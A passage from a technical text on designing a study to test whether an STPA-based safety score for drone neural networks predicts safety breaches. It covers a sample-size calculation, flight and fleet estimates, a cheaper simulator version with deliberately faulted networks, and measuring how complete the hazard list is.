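To estimate the size of the study, split the combinations into a better-scoring and a worse-scoring half with equal numbers of flights. If the score is worthless, each breach is equally likely to come from either half. If the worse-scoring half has twice the breach rate, two-thirds of the breaches will come from it. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of breaches needed is roughly:

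$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12} + 0.84\sqrt{\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac13}}{\tfrac23 - \tfrac12}\right)^2 \approx 68$$

At one breach per 1,000 flights, this takes 68,000 flights, which 500 drones making ten flights a day would complete in about two weeks. If breaches cluster on a few bad routes, the study would need more flights. For collisions that occur once in a million flights, the same fleet would need 37 years. A practical study can therefore show only that the score predicts near misses. Further evidence would be needed that near misses predict collisions, and they may not if the two have different causes.

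A team without a fleet could run a cheaper version in a simulator. One group would train 40 networks and plant faults in some of them, a second would score all 40 using the STPA analysis and a few tests, and a third would run each network through thousands of simulated flights. This would test whether the scores predict which networks perform badly, but only in conditions that the simulator includes.

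The study with real drones would also measure completeness directly from flights, so the team would not have to estimate it from the overlap between two lists. If 17 of the 68 breaches had causes that were not on the STPA list, the list would have missed the causes of a quarter of these near misses.
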